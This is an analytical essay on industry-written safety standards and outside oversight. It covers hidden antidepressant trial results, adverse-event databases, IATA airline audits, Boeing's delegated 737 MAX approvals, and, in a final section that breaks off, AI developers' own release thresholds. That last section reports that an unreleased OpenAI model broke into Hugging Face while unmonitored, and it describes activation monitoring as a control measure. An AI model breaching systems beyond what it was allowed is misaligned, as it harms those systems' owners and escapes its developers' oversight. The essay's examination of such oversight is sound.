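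One test of an industry-written standard is whether anyone outside the membership can reject, amend or enforce it. Regulators can do all three with ICH's guidelines, although amending them is easiest before adoption. The FDA can enforce USP's standards and replace an inadequate test, but only Congress could stop a standard from having legal force. These powers are weaker than a general veto, such as the one a government agency holds over the rules of FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The British marketing code gives outsiders the least power. They can complain and sit on the appeal board, but they can't change the code, and the regulator enforces only the law behind it.

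These powers protect the public only if someone uses them. The US Department of the Interior could have refused the API drilling standards that it adopted before Deepwater Horizon. The MHRA could have complained to the PMCPA far more often than seven times in nine years, although it also investigated some advertisements itself. An outsider should ask when a regulator last rejected a draft or forced a change, and what happened next. The FDA's part in rewriting the heparin tests is a good example. If nobody can give an example, it is more likely that nobody outside the industry is examining the standard closely than that the standard is excellent.

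A regulator with full control over how companies test drugs still can't ensure that doctors learn the results unless companies also register their trials and disclose what they find, including results that hurt sales.

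## Making unfavourable results public: drug trials and side effects

A drug company can follow ICH's testing rules exactly and still mislead doctors by choosing which trials to publish. Suppose it runs ten trials of a drug that does nothing, and each trial has a 5% chance of favouring the drug by luck. The chance that at least one trial looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company publishes only that trial, every number in the article may be accurate, but a doctor who reads it will wrongly conclude that the drug works.

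### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

Researchers can measure this kind of selection in the United States because the FDA sees trial results that doctors may not. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plans before the trials start, so the company can't later hide a trial or change what the trial was supposed to measure.

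*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. Turner and colleagues searched the medical literature for each trial and compared any published result with the FDA's. The table combines counts from Drug Store News (*NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published*) and Medical Xpress (2008).

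| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have found 48 (94%) reported as positive. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. Unpublished trials explain about half of that gap. If companies had left the same 23 trials unpublished but described the rest as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive but that journals presented as positive.

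The antidepressants still helped on average, but the published benefit was about a third too large, which matters to a patient deciding whether it is worth the side effects. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, the gap between the average patient on the drug and the average patient on a placebo, measured in standard deviations. For these drugs it was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. The comparison can't show who was to blame for each missing trial, since a journal may have rejected an article that the company wanted to publish.

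### From promises to law

The industry first responded in 2002, when PhRMA, the American drug manufacturers' trade association, adopted principles that committed its members to communicate the "meaningful" results of their trials whatever the outcome. But each company judged for itself which results were meaningful, and outsiders had no full list of trials, so they could not check whether companies kept the promise. The US government had opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it.

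In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. He alleged that the company had published only one of its studies in children and teenagers and had withheld others that failed to show a benefit or suggested a higher risk of suicidal behaviour. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled within three months for $2.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size, and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

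The editors of leading medical journals had more leverage, because drug companies want to publish there to persuade doctors. In September 2004 the editors announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Nobody knows at that stage whether the drug will work, so the company can't register only the successes. A register entry also names the trial's primary outcome, the main measure by which its organisers will judge the drug. If they later emphasise a different measure, readers can notice the switch. In 2005, registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up to the 2008 paper.

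Congress passed a law in 2007 that requires companies and researchers to register most trials of FDA-regulated products beyond the earliest stage and to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of the trial's completion. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker run by the Bennett Institute at Oxford University, the requirement to post results took full effect only for trials due after January 2018.

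### Newer antidepressants

The follow-up looked at 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 trials that the FDA judged positive and seven (47%) of the other 15. For the older drugs, journals had accurately reported 11% of the trials the FDA had not judged positive, on a slightly different count from the one in 2008. The exaggeration in the drugs' effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

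The eight negative trials that doctors could not read about properly all tested just two of the four drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. Five trials of vilazodone and one of desvenlafaxine never appeared in a journal. Two more desvenlafaxine trials appeared only in a single article that combined their results. The combined result was statistically significant only because the article used a different method from the FDA's to handle patients who dropped out. The article did disclose that each trial had failed on its own, but only from the fifth page of its results section onwards.

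Turner, Cipriani and colleagues give a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the eight trials without a number never did. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to hide a trial once they have announced it, although the unregistered trials may also have been older, from a time when companies faced less scrutiny. Registration didn't guarantee honest reporting, because both of the combined desvenlafaxine trials had registry numbers.

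The researchers think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement. But they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway, and four drugs are a small sample.

### The results still missing

In spring 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have done nothing wrong. Citeline, which sells trial-disclosure services, points out that the reminders seem to have included trials with a valid extension or with results that officials were still checking.

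Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, disagreed about the usual cause in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026). In their experience, most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. French figures partly support them. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, for trials completed in France in 2021, private sponsors made 69% of results available in registries within three years and public sponsors only 21%. Public hospitals have no share price to protect, so concealment for profit can't be the main reason they don't report results.

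For someone relying on the evidence, the motive matters less than whether the missing trials went worse than the published ones. The 29.6% figure doesn't show whether they did, because outsiders don't know the missing results. An insurer deciding whether to pay for a drug would be wise to look up its unreported trials one by one.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, so a sponsor that reports a trial's results a year late could in theory owe $3.65 million. In practice the FDA first sends a warning called a pre-notice. Wicks and Clissold count 232 of these since 2013, but only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table lists no fine against any of the eight recipients, which makes the threat of a fine a weak deterrent. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency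 sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its pre-notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Companies seem to do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. *Study*, a July 2026 news report from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, describes research on studies that the FDA required, or companies promised, when it approved a drug. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and made the vast majority of the results public. But results are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit.

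The register is useful even when the FDA doesn't enforce the law. It lists trials before their results exist, so the Oxford group can check for overdue results and name the sponsors without any company's help. PhRMA's 2002 promise gave outsiders no comparable way to check.

### Who reports side effects, and to whom

Even if every trial result were published, rare harms would be missed because trials are too small to reveal them. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale.

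Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors and patients can choose whether to report a suspected reaction, as the MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum* explains, but companies are legally required to report. The scheme receives around 60,000 reports in an average year, according to Cave's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*.

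The American equivalent is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 the FDA moved it into a larger system called AEMS, which publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million reports on the day AEMS opened, and more than two million have arrived in each full year since 2018.

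Suppose a doctor tells a manufacturer that a patient developed liver failure while taking its new drug. The company must first decide whether the event is serious, a category that includes death, danger to life, a hospital stay and lasting disability. It must then check whether the event is unexpected, meaning that the drug's label doesn't already mention it. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the company must report a serious and unexpected event to the FDA within 15 calendar days of receiving the information, even if it doesn't believe its drug was the cause. Less urgent cases go into periodic reports.

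The regulator holds the database for good reasons. A manufacturer has an interest in explaining away a bad report, and if companies ran the database, it might be able to keep the report out, as members of the chemical industry's closed incident database can. A manufacturer also knows mainly about its own products, while the regulator can compare all of them. It is also easier for a regulator to receive reports directly from doctors than from pilots reporting their own mistakes to the FAA, because a doctor who reports a side effect is usually describing a problem with someone else's product.

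The regulator that examines the reports also approved the drug, so it may be slow to admit a mistake. Giving outsiders access to the reports helps with this. British officials analysed Yellow Card data almost entirely in-house for decades, according to the *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme*, which the government commissioned as requests from outsiders increased. American law requires the FDA to screen its reports regularly and post possible new risks on its website.

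### How much goes unreported

The British government estimated that only about 5% to 10% of suspected drug reactions are reported to the Yellow Card scheme (Hansard, 2004). The estimate is old and combines very different cases. Officials thought people were more likely to report serious reactions and those not listed on the label, which are the ones regulators most need to hear about.

As with pilots' reports, a rising total may not mean more danger, because publicity and lawsuits change the share of side effects that people report. The totals also don't show which drugs are the most dangerous. Lakhan found 662,612 reports for Humira, an arthritis drug, more than for any other product, but warns that counts depend partly on how many people take a drug and how long it has been on the market. The databases don't record how many people took each drug without side effects, so no one can calculate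 a patient's risk from them.

### Finding a signal without knowing the risk

Analysts get around this partly by comparing reports with other reports. In a disproportionality analysis, they ask whether a particular reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Liver failure | All other reactions | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
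| All other drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the new drug's reports (40 ÷ 2,000) and 0.5% of the reports for all other drugs (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio:

2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

If the new drug's reports had followed the usual pattern, about 10 would have involved liver failure, but 40 did. A common rule of thumb flags a drug for closer study when the ratio of actual to expected reports of a side effect is at least 2, there are at least three such reports, and a statistical test suggests that the excess is not just chance. With 40 reports and a ratio of about 4, this drug would easily qualify.

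The ratio doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely, because it would be the same whether the 2,000 reports came from 20,000 patients or 20 million. Publicity and other side effects can also distort it. If a newspaper article about the drug prompts another 40 reports of old liver failure cases, the ratio rises to almost 8, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. If the drug also causes a rash that brings in 6,000 extra reports, liver failure falls to 0.5% of the drug's reports and the ratio drops to 1, so the signal disappears even though just as many patients have liver failure.

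The FDA adds that its database contains duplicates and unverified reports, and that the patient's illness or another medicine may have caused a reported reaction. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a drug, and a low one is only weak evidence that the drug is safe.

### Why heart attacks hid the danger of Vioxx

These methods work best when a drug causes something unusual. Doctors noticed thalidomide's effects because the limb defects it caused are normally very rare. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

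The best evidence came from Merck's trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Merck randomly assigned 2,586 patients to rofecoxib or a placebo. Those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would see about one extra case every three years, too few to distinguish from chance. Among a million patients, the same difference would mean about 7,200 extra cases a year. Doctors report only the cases they suspect a drug caused, so most of these would never reach the database. Even if many did, they would stand out less than reports of a rare illness, because heart attacks are common in reports about other drugs too.

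A comparison group solves this problem because it shows how many heart attacks would have happened anyway. There had been a warning in 2000, when patients on rofecoxib in an earlier trial had several times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and without a placebo group the trial couldn't rule that out. But the journal article about the trial left out three heart attacks among the rofecoxib patients, which would have brought their total to 20, compared with 4 among those on naproxen. The researchers later explained that the three had occurred after the planned cut-off date for counting heart problems. The FDA had made the full figures public in 2001, years before the journal's editors raised concerns about the article.

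The 2007 law that required companies to post trial results also directed the FDA to build a system for searching insurance claims and health records. This data includes people who took a drug and stayed well, so researchers can calculate the actual rates of side effects without waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem.

### Two questions about a favourable result

An outsider who sees a favourable result should check whether the company registered the study before anyone knew how it would turn out, because a company that registers a study after seeing the data could have left its failed studies unregistered. The register gives the registration date, which should be earlier than the first patient's enrolment, and the primary outcome, which should match the one the company now emphasises.

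The outsider should also ask whether somebody outside the company holds the complete set of studies. A trade association doesn't count if its members decide what to send it. The FDA's set allowed Turner and colleagues to find the missing antidepressant trials, many of which companies had run before registration was common. It also allowed them to recognise that the combined desvenlafaxine article, whose trials were on the register, was misleading. But the researchers relied on reviews of approved drugs, so they could not examine drugs that companies abandoned or that the FDA turned down.

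Both questions apply to any company that tests its own product, including an AI developer that publishes evaluations of its own models. If the company won't disclose how many studies it ran, outsiders should assume it published only the ones that went well.

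## Checking compliance: airline audits and Boeing's delegated approvals

Anyone can look up whether a drug company registered a trial, but outsiders can't easily see whether an airline trains its crews properly or how an aircraft manufacturer's engineers tested a control system. Someone has to go inside and check, and outsiders then have to decide whether to rely on that person.

The airlines' trade association runs a safety audit that regulators in many countries use. For American aircraft, the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Foreign regulators accepted that arrangement for decades, until two almost new Boeing aircraft crashed within five months.

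### How an airline passes the audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents more than 370 airlines, which carry about 85% of the world's air traffic. It launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. Since 2006, airlines have had to pass the audit to belong to IATA, and the three global airline alliances also require it, according to aviation.travel's *IATA Operational Safety Audit at World Safety and Operations Conference*. An airline therefore can't benefit from IATA's reputation as a member without at least undergoing the audit.

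IATA writes the audit's standards, which now number 916. The *IOSA Program Manual* (2024) explains that most come from IATA's own publications and the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. An oversight group reviews changes, and the head of the audit programme gives final approval. Where a standard draws on both American and European regulations, IATA uses the less stringent requirement. This is reasonable for a worldwide minimum, since an airline that obeys its own regulator shouldn't fail for not following another's rules. But passing the audit therefore doesn't show that an airline meets the stricter requirement.

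Outside firms used to do the auditing. ARGUS PROS's *PROS Support Program White Paper* (2024) describes the company as one of four that IATA had accredited. IATA has since replaced these firms with freelance auditors it recruits, trains and assigns. An IATA presentation (2022) lists more consistent auditing and "financial autonomy" among the aims of the change. This moved IOSA away from third-party certification, because the trade association now checks its own members.

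IATA's *IOSA FAQs* (2022) deny that this creates a conflict of interest, on the grounds that the auditors are independent and follow conflict-of-interest rules. An auditor can't have advised the airline in the past two years, hold a financial interest in it or have close relatives there. These rules cover the auditor's interests but not IATA's, and IATA loses a member whenever it removes one from the register. However, an IATA fact sheet (2026) reports that the 229 audits under the new system in 2025 found, on average, twice as many failures as the old kind, despite covering fewer standards. That doesn't suggest leniency, but the new audits also concentrate on each airline's likely weak spots, so the figures can't show which auditors are stricter.

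The airline must pay IATA the full cost before the audit can start. Because IATA chooses the auditors, they don't have to please an airline to get their next job. An airline can object to one auditor without giving a reason if it does so at least 90 days ahead.

The auditors spend about five days at the airline and must watch certain activities directly, such as a flight and a simulator session. When they discover that some pilots have missed required training, for example, they record a "finding" if this breaks a standard, or an "observation" if it only departs from a recommended practice. The airline must fix findings but not observations. It has 45 days to agree a plan with IATA that deals with the cause of each finding. It then sends evidence of the changes, which an auditor or an authorised IATA employee verifies.

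A new applicant joins the register only after closing every audit finding, which it must do within 12 months. Registration lasts two years. An airline that hasn't closed the findings of its next audit by then comes off the register, although IATA can allow up to 120 extra days in special circumstances. Registered airlines must also tell IATA about accidents and regulators' sanctions within 30 days, and IATA can respond with an extra audit.

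The public sees only the register, which includes short notes, such as that an airline's registration is provisional. The audit report belongs to the airline, which decides who may read it. IATA refuses to share the report with other airlines and similar users if disclosure laws could force them to publish it. Auditors now also rate how well an airline's safety systems work in practice, but an airline can pass with a low rating, and the rating is confidential too.

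### Who relies on it

Airlines often sell seats on a partner's flights under their own flight numbers (codesharing). A careful airline will want to inspect its partner first, so a partner with ten such agreements could face ten inspections. With IOSA, all ten airlines can read one report. IATA estimates that this has avoided more than 6,400 redundant audits. The airlines that read the reports have a reason to want strict audits, because a partner's crash could kill their own customers.

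Regulators use the audit too. The FAA considers it when approving foreign codeshare partners, and the European Union's aviation regulator does so when authorising foreign airlines to fly there. China's regulator has included the audit in its guidance on codeshare audits. In May 2026 the register listed 449 airlines, 94 of which were not IATA members. Those 94 didn't need the audit to stay in IATA, so they presumably found it commercially useful.

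### Are registered airlines safer because of the audit?

Registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for unregistered ones (IATA, 2026). Most of these accidents killed nobody, because IATA also counts those that only seriously damage an aircraft. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The rates imply that registered airlines made about 79% of all flights, so at the average accident rate they would have had about 40 of the year's 51 accidents, but they had 30 (IATA, 2026).

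IATA's fact sheet cites the gap as proof that the audit improves safety. But the two groups also differ in other ways. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights, while North Asian airlines had 0.16. Turboprops, the propeller aircraft that often serve small airports, had 4.08, compared with 1.03 for jets. The table shows how large a gap aircraft type alone could produce if the audit had no effect. Its turboprop shares are invented, but together they roughly match the number of turboprop flights worldwide.

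| | Assumed share of flights by turboprop | Accident rate this would produce | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered airlines | 4% | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Unregistered airlines | 30% | 1.95 | 2.55 |

On these assumptions, aircraft type would account for about half of the gap, before any adjustment for region, national regulator or airline wealth.

In IATA's figures for 2025, registered airlines outside IATA did not share its members' low accident rate. IATA's members, all of which are registered, had 21 accidents, so the other nine accidents at registered airlines must have involved non-members. The published rates imply that these registered non-members made only about 1.4 million flights, which gives them roughly six accidents per million, a worse rate than that of unregistered airlines. Nine accidents are too few to prove much, though, and the same calculation for 2023 and 2024 leaves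 registered non-members with only one accident a year.

The audit may be useful to an airline choosing a codeshare partner even if it didn't make the partner safer, as long as it screens out dangerous airlines and adds information beyond the partner's region and fleet. A regulator hoping to reduce accidents needs stronger evidence, showing that the audit itself makes airlines safer. Researchers could test whether accident rates fell faster after 2006 among airlines that took the audit only because IATA made it compulsory that year than among similar airlines outside IATA.

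IOSA also covers only how airlines operate and maintain their aircraft, not whether the manufacturer designed them safely. Ethiopian Airlines was an IATA member, and so had passed the audit, when one of its new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in March 2019.

### How Boeing's employees came to approve Boeing's work

An American airliner needs three kinds of approval from the FAA:

- A type certificate confirms that the design meets safety rules.
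- A production certificate confirms that the factory can build aircraft to that design.
- An airworthiness certificate confirms that one particular aircraft is safe to operate.

The FAA has long delegated much of this work. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, and these engineers dealt directly with FAA specialists. Since 2009, Boeing has worked under a broader arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which the FAA authorises a unit inside the company. Boeing largely chose the unit's members until the law changed in 2020. FAA (2026) describes the unit, whose members are Boeing employees, as an independent group that represents the agency.

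By November 2016 the FAA had handed this unit 79 of the 87 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met the rules, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA office that supervised the unit had just over 40 staff, while about 1,500 people at Boeing worked on delegated approvals.

### What the FAA did and did not know about the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

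Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed. It needed signals of both a steep angle and a strong g-force, and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the movement to 2.5 degrees. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger it, and it could activate repeatedly. The stabiliser could move a little less than five degrees in the direction MCAS moved it, so two activations might bring it to its limit if the pilots didn't correct them.

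Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". FAA rules don't allow a single failure to have catastrophic results, so a higher rating could have forced Boeing to use both of the aircraft's angle sensors. The rating assumed that pilots would react correctly within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee, revealed that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency.

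The House investigators also found notes from a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. Training was expensive for Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

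In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who handled training agreed, still believing MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

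The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the low-speed version of MCAS, but the engineers and training officials who most needed the information did not. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a technical review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that details of MCAS were scattered across many documents and that nobody had assessed the system as a whole. The reviewers thought that FAA specialists would probably have demanded closer study if they had fully understood the system.

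The inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. That process allowed a company to change a critical system late in development without making sure that the right officials understood the change.

### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated angle sensor. MCAS responded to the false reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people aboard died.

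The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, as instructed, but couldn't move it by hand at such high speed. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346.

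The decision in December was the FAA's own, so delegation can't explain all of what went wrong. But the whole system lost its credibility abroad after the crashes. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and Europe followed, while the FAA waited until 13 March. When the FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly again in November 2020, European regulators no longer relied on its judgment. They completed their own review and approved the aircraft two months later.

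### Pressure on the people who sign

An employee who represents the regulator may have to delay a product that their managers want to sell. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The international reviewers also found signs of undue pressure.

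Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit, and managers who interfere with the unit's work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Before delegating approval of a new safety-critical feature, the FAA must also review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

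The law also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish members through their pay or the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. A ban on pressuring members is less effective when the company controls their raises.

In a later case, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that it could be delivered on time, although the member had judged that it didn't meet the standards. This was among the violations between September 2023 and February 2024 for which the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine in September 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing has since paid, but that the payment wasn't disclosed at first. The fine is less than the price of one aircraft, so by itself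 it is unlikely to change a manager's view of a late delivery.

### A missing set of bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. None of the 177 people aboard died. The NTSB found that factory workers had opened the plug for a repair and that nobody had refitted the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the work, so nothing prompted its inspectors to check it.

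Government inspectors gave this aircraft its airworthiness certificate, so delegation was not to blame for its final approval. FAA (2025) confirms that the agency stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and it had not yet restored that power when the Alaska aircraft left the factory in 2023. The inspectors did not discover the missing bolts, which were behind a cabin wall. Replacing company inspectors with government ones achieves little if both inspect the aircraft after the evidence is hidden. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, but also criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's records.

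### How Boeing got its powers back

*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that after the blowout, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and that it had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026. Meanwhile, the FAA tested whether Boeing could be trusted to issue airworthiness certificates again. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. (Boeing had lost this power for the 787 in 2022 because of quality problems.) The FAA found comparable results in both sets of weeks and restored Boeing's full power to issue certificates from 20 July 2026.

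This was a better comparison than the one between registered and unregistered airlines, because the same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks. But Boeing knew it was being tested, and the FAA's announcement doesn't include the figures outsiders would need to judge how close the results were. Matching results also show only that Boeing's checkers are as good as the FAA's inspectors, and the door plug case had already shown that those inspectors could miss defects.

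The powers that Boeing lost and regained also had little to do with MCAS. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, but in the two MAX aircraft that crashed, the design itself was dangerous. Boeing kept its wider delegation, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025. To judge whether the FAA has fixed the problem behind the crashes, an outsider should therefore look at how it now handles design changes. In November 2026 the inspector general opened an audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

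### Why not let the FAA check everything?

In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 extra employees and $1.8 billion a year. Even with the money, the FAA would have to hire many of those employees from the companies they would be checking, because few other people know how to design an airliner.

Delegation can also free regulators for more important work. The FAA argues that more government inspectors can watch critical stages of assembly now that Boeing issues the final certificates. The missing bolts support this argument, because an inspector could most easily have noticed they were missing before workers closed the cabin wall.

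A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary reviewed certification in 2020 and recommended keeping delegation while improving it. Supporters of delegation can also point to aviation's long-term record, which improved worldwide from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Many things other than certification contributed to that improvement, but it is evidence against the idea that delegation usually produces dangerous aircraft. Deciding what a regulator should never delegate is harder. A regulator can reasonably delegate routine calculations on a familiar part, but it should itself review new software that can overpower the pilots.

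### Conditions for relying on a check

Auditors should not depend on the company they audit for their income or their next job. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of reducing that dependence at factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013). Normally, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. IOSA also assigns its auditors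 centrally, but the fund that pays them belongs to the airlines' own association.

A company's own employees can still do useful checks if managers can't punish them for an unwelcome answer. An outsider should ask who sets the checkers' pay, who can dismiss them and whether they can go straight to the regulator. A specific legal protection protects them better than a promise, as it does for pilots who report mistakes to NASA. The outsider should also ask when the checkers last delayed a product, just as they would ask when a regulator last rejected an industry's draft.

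The regulator must also hear about every important change, in one place and with an explanation of its possible effects. MCAS became more powerful after officials had formed their view of it, and no single document showed them the whole system. A company should have to reopen an approval whenever it changes something the approval depended on.

Finally, the regulator needs enough skilled staff to repeat some of the checks. If it rechecks 5% of approvals at random and a company has made 20 bad ones, it has about a 64% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If there is only one bad approval, the chance is 5%, so random checks would probably have missed MCAS. The regulator therefore has to examine the few most dangerous features itself every time, and its engineers must know enough to identify them.

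## Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

Frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, whereas an American airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it. Governments sometimes step in after release, as in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Developers publish their pre-release rules in safety frameworks, which link a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards the company promises.

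### From a danger to a decision

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. The company's handling of a model named Astra in the summer of 2026 illustrates the usual steps:

1. The company names a danger. One of OpenAI's is that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks.
2. It sets a capability threshold. OpenAI's top level for cyberattacks is Critical. A model reaches it if it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step.
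3. It chooses tests, such as asking the model to break into practice networks.
4. It runs them. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level.
5. It decides what the results mean. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical.
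6. It applies the safeguards. For Astra these included software that reads the model's internal activity at every word fragment and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the model needs. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Because these measures used computing power and delayed training, the case is some evidence that a threshold can change what a company does.

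But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged the results. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its systems. The safeguards work only if the company measures capability correctly. OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

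### Three companies' limits for one danger

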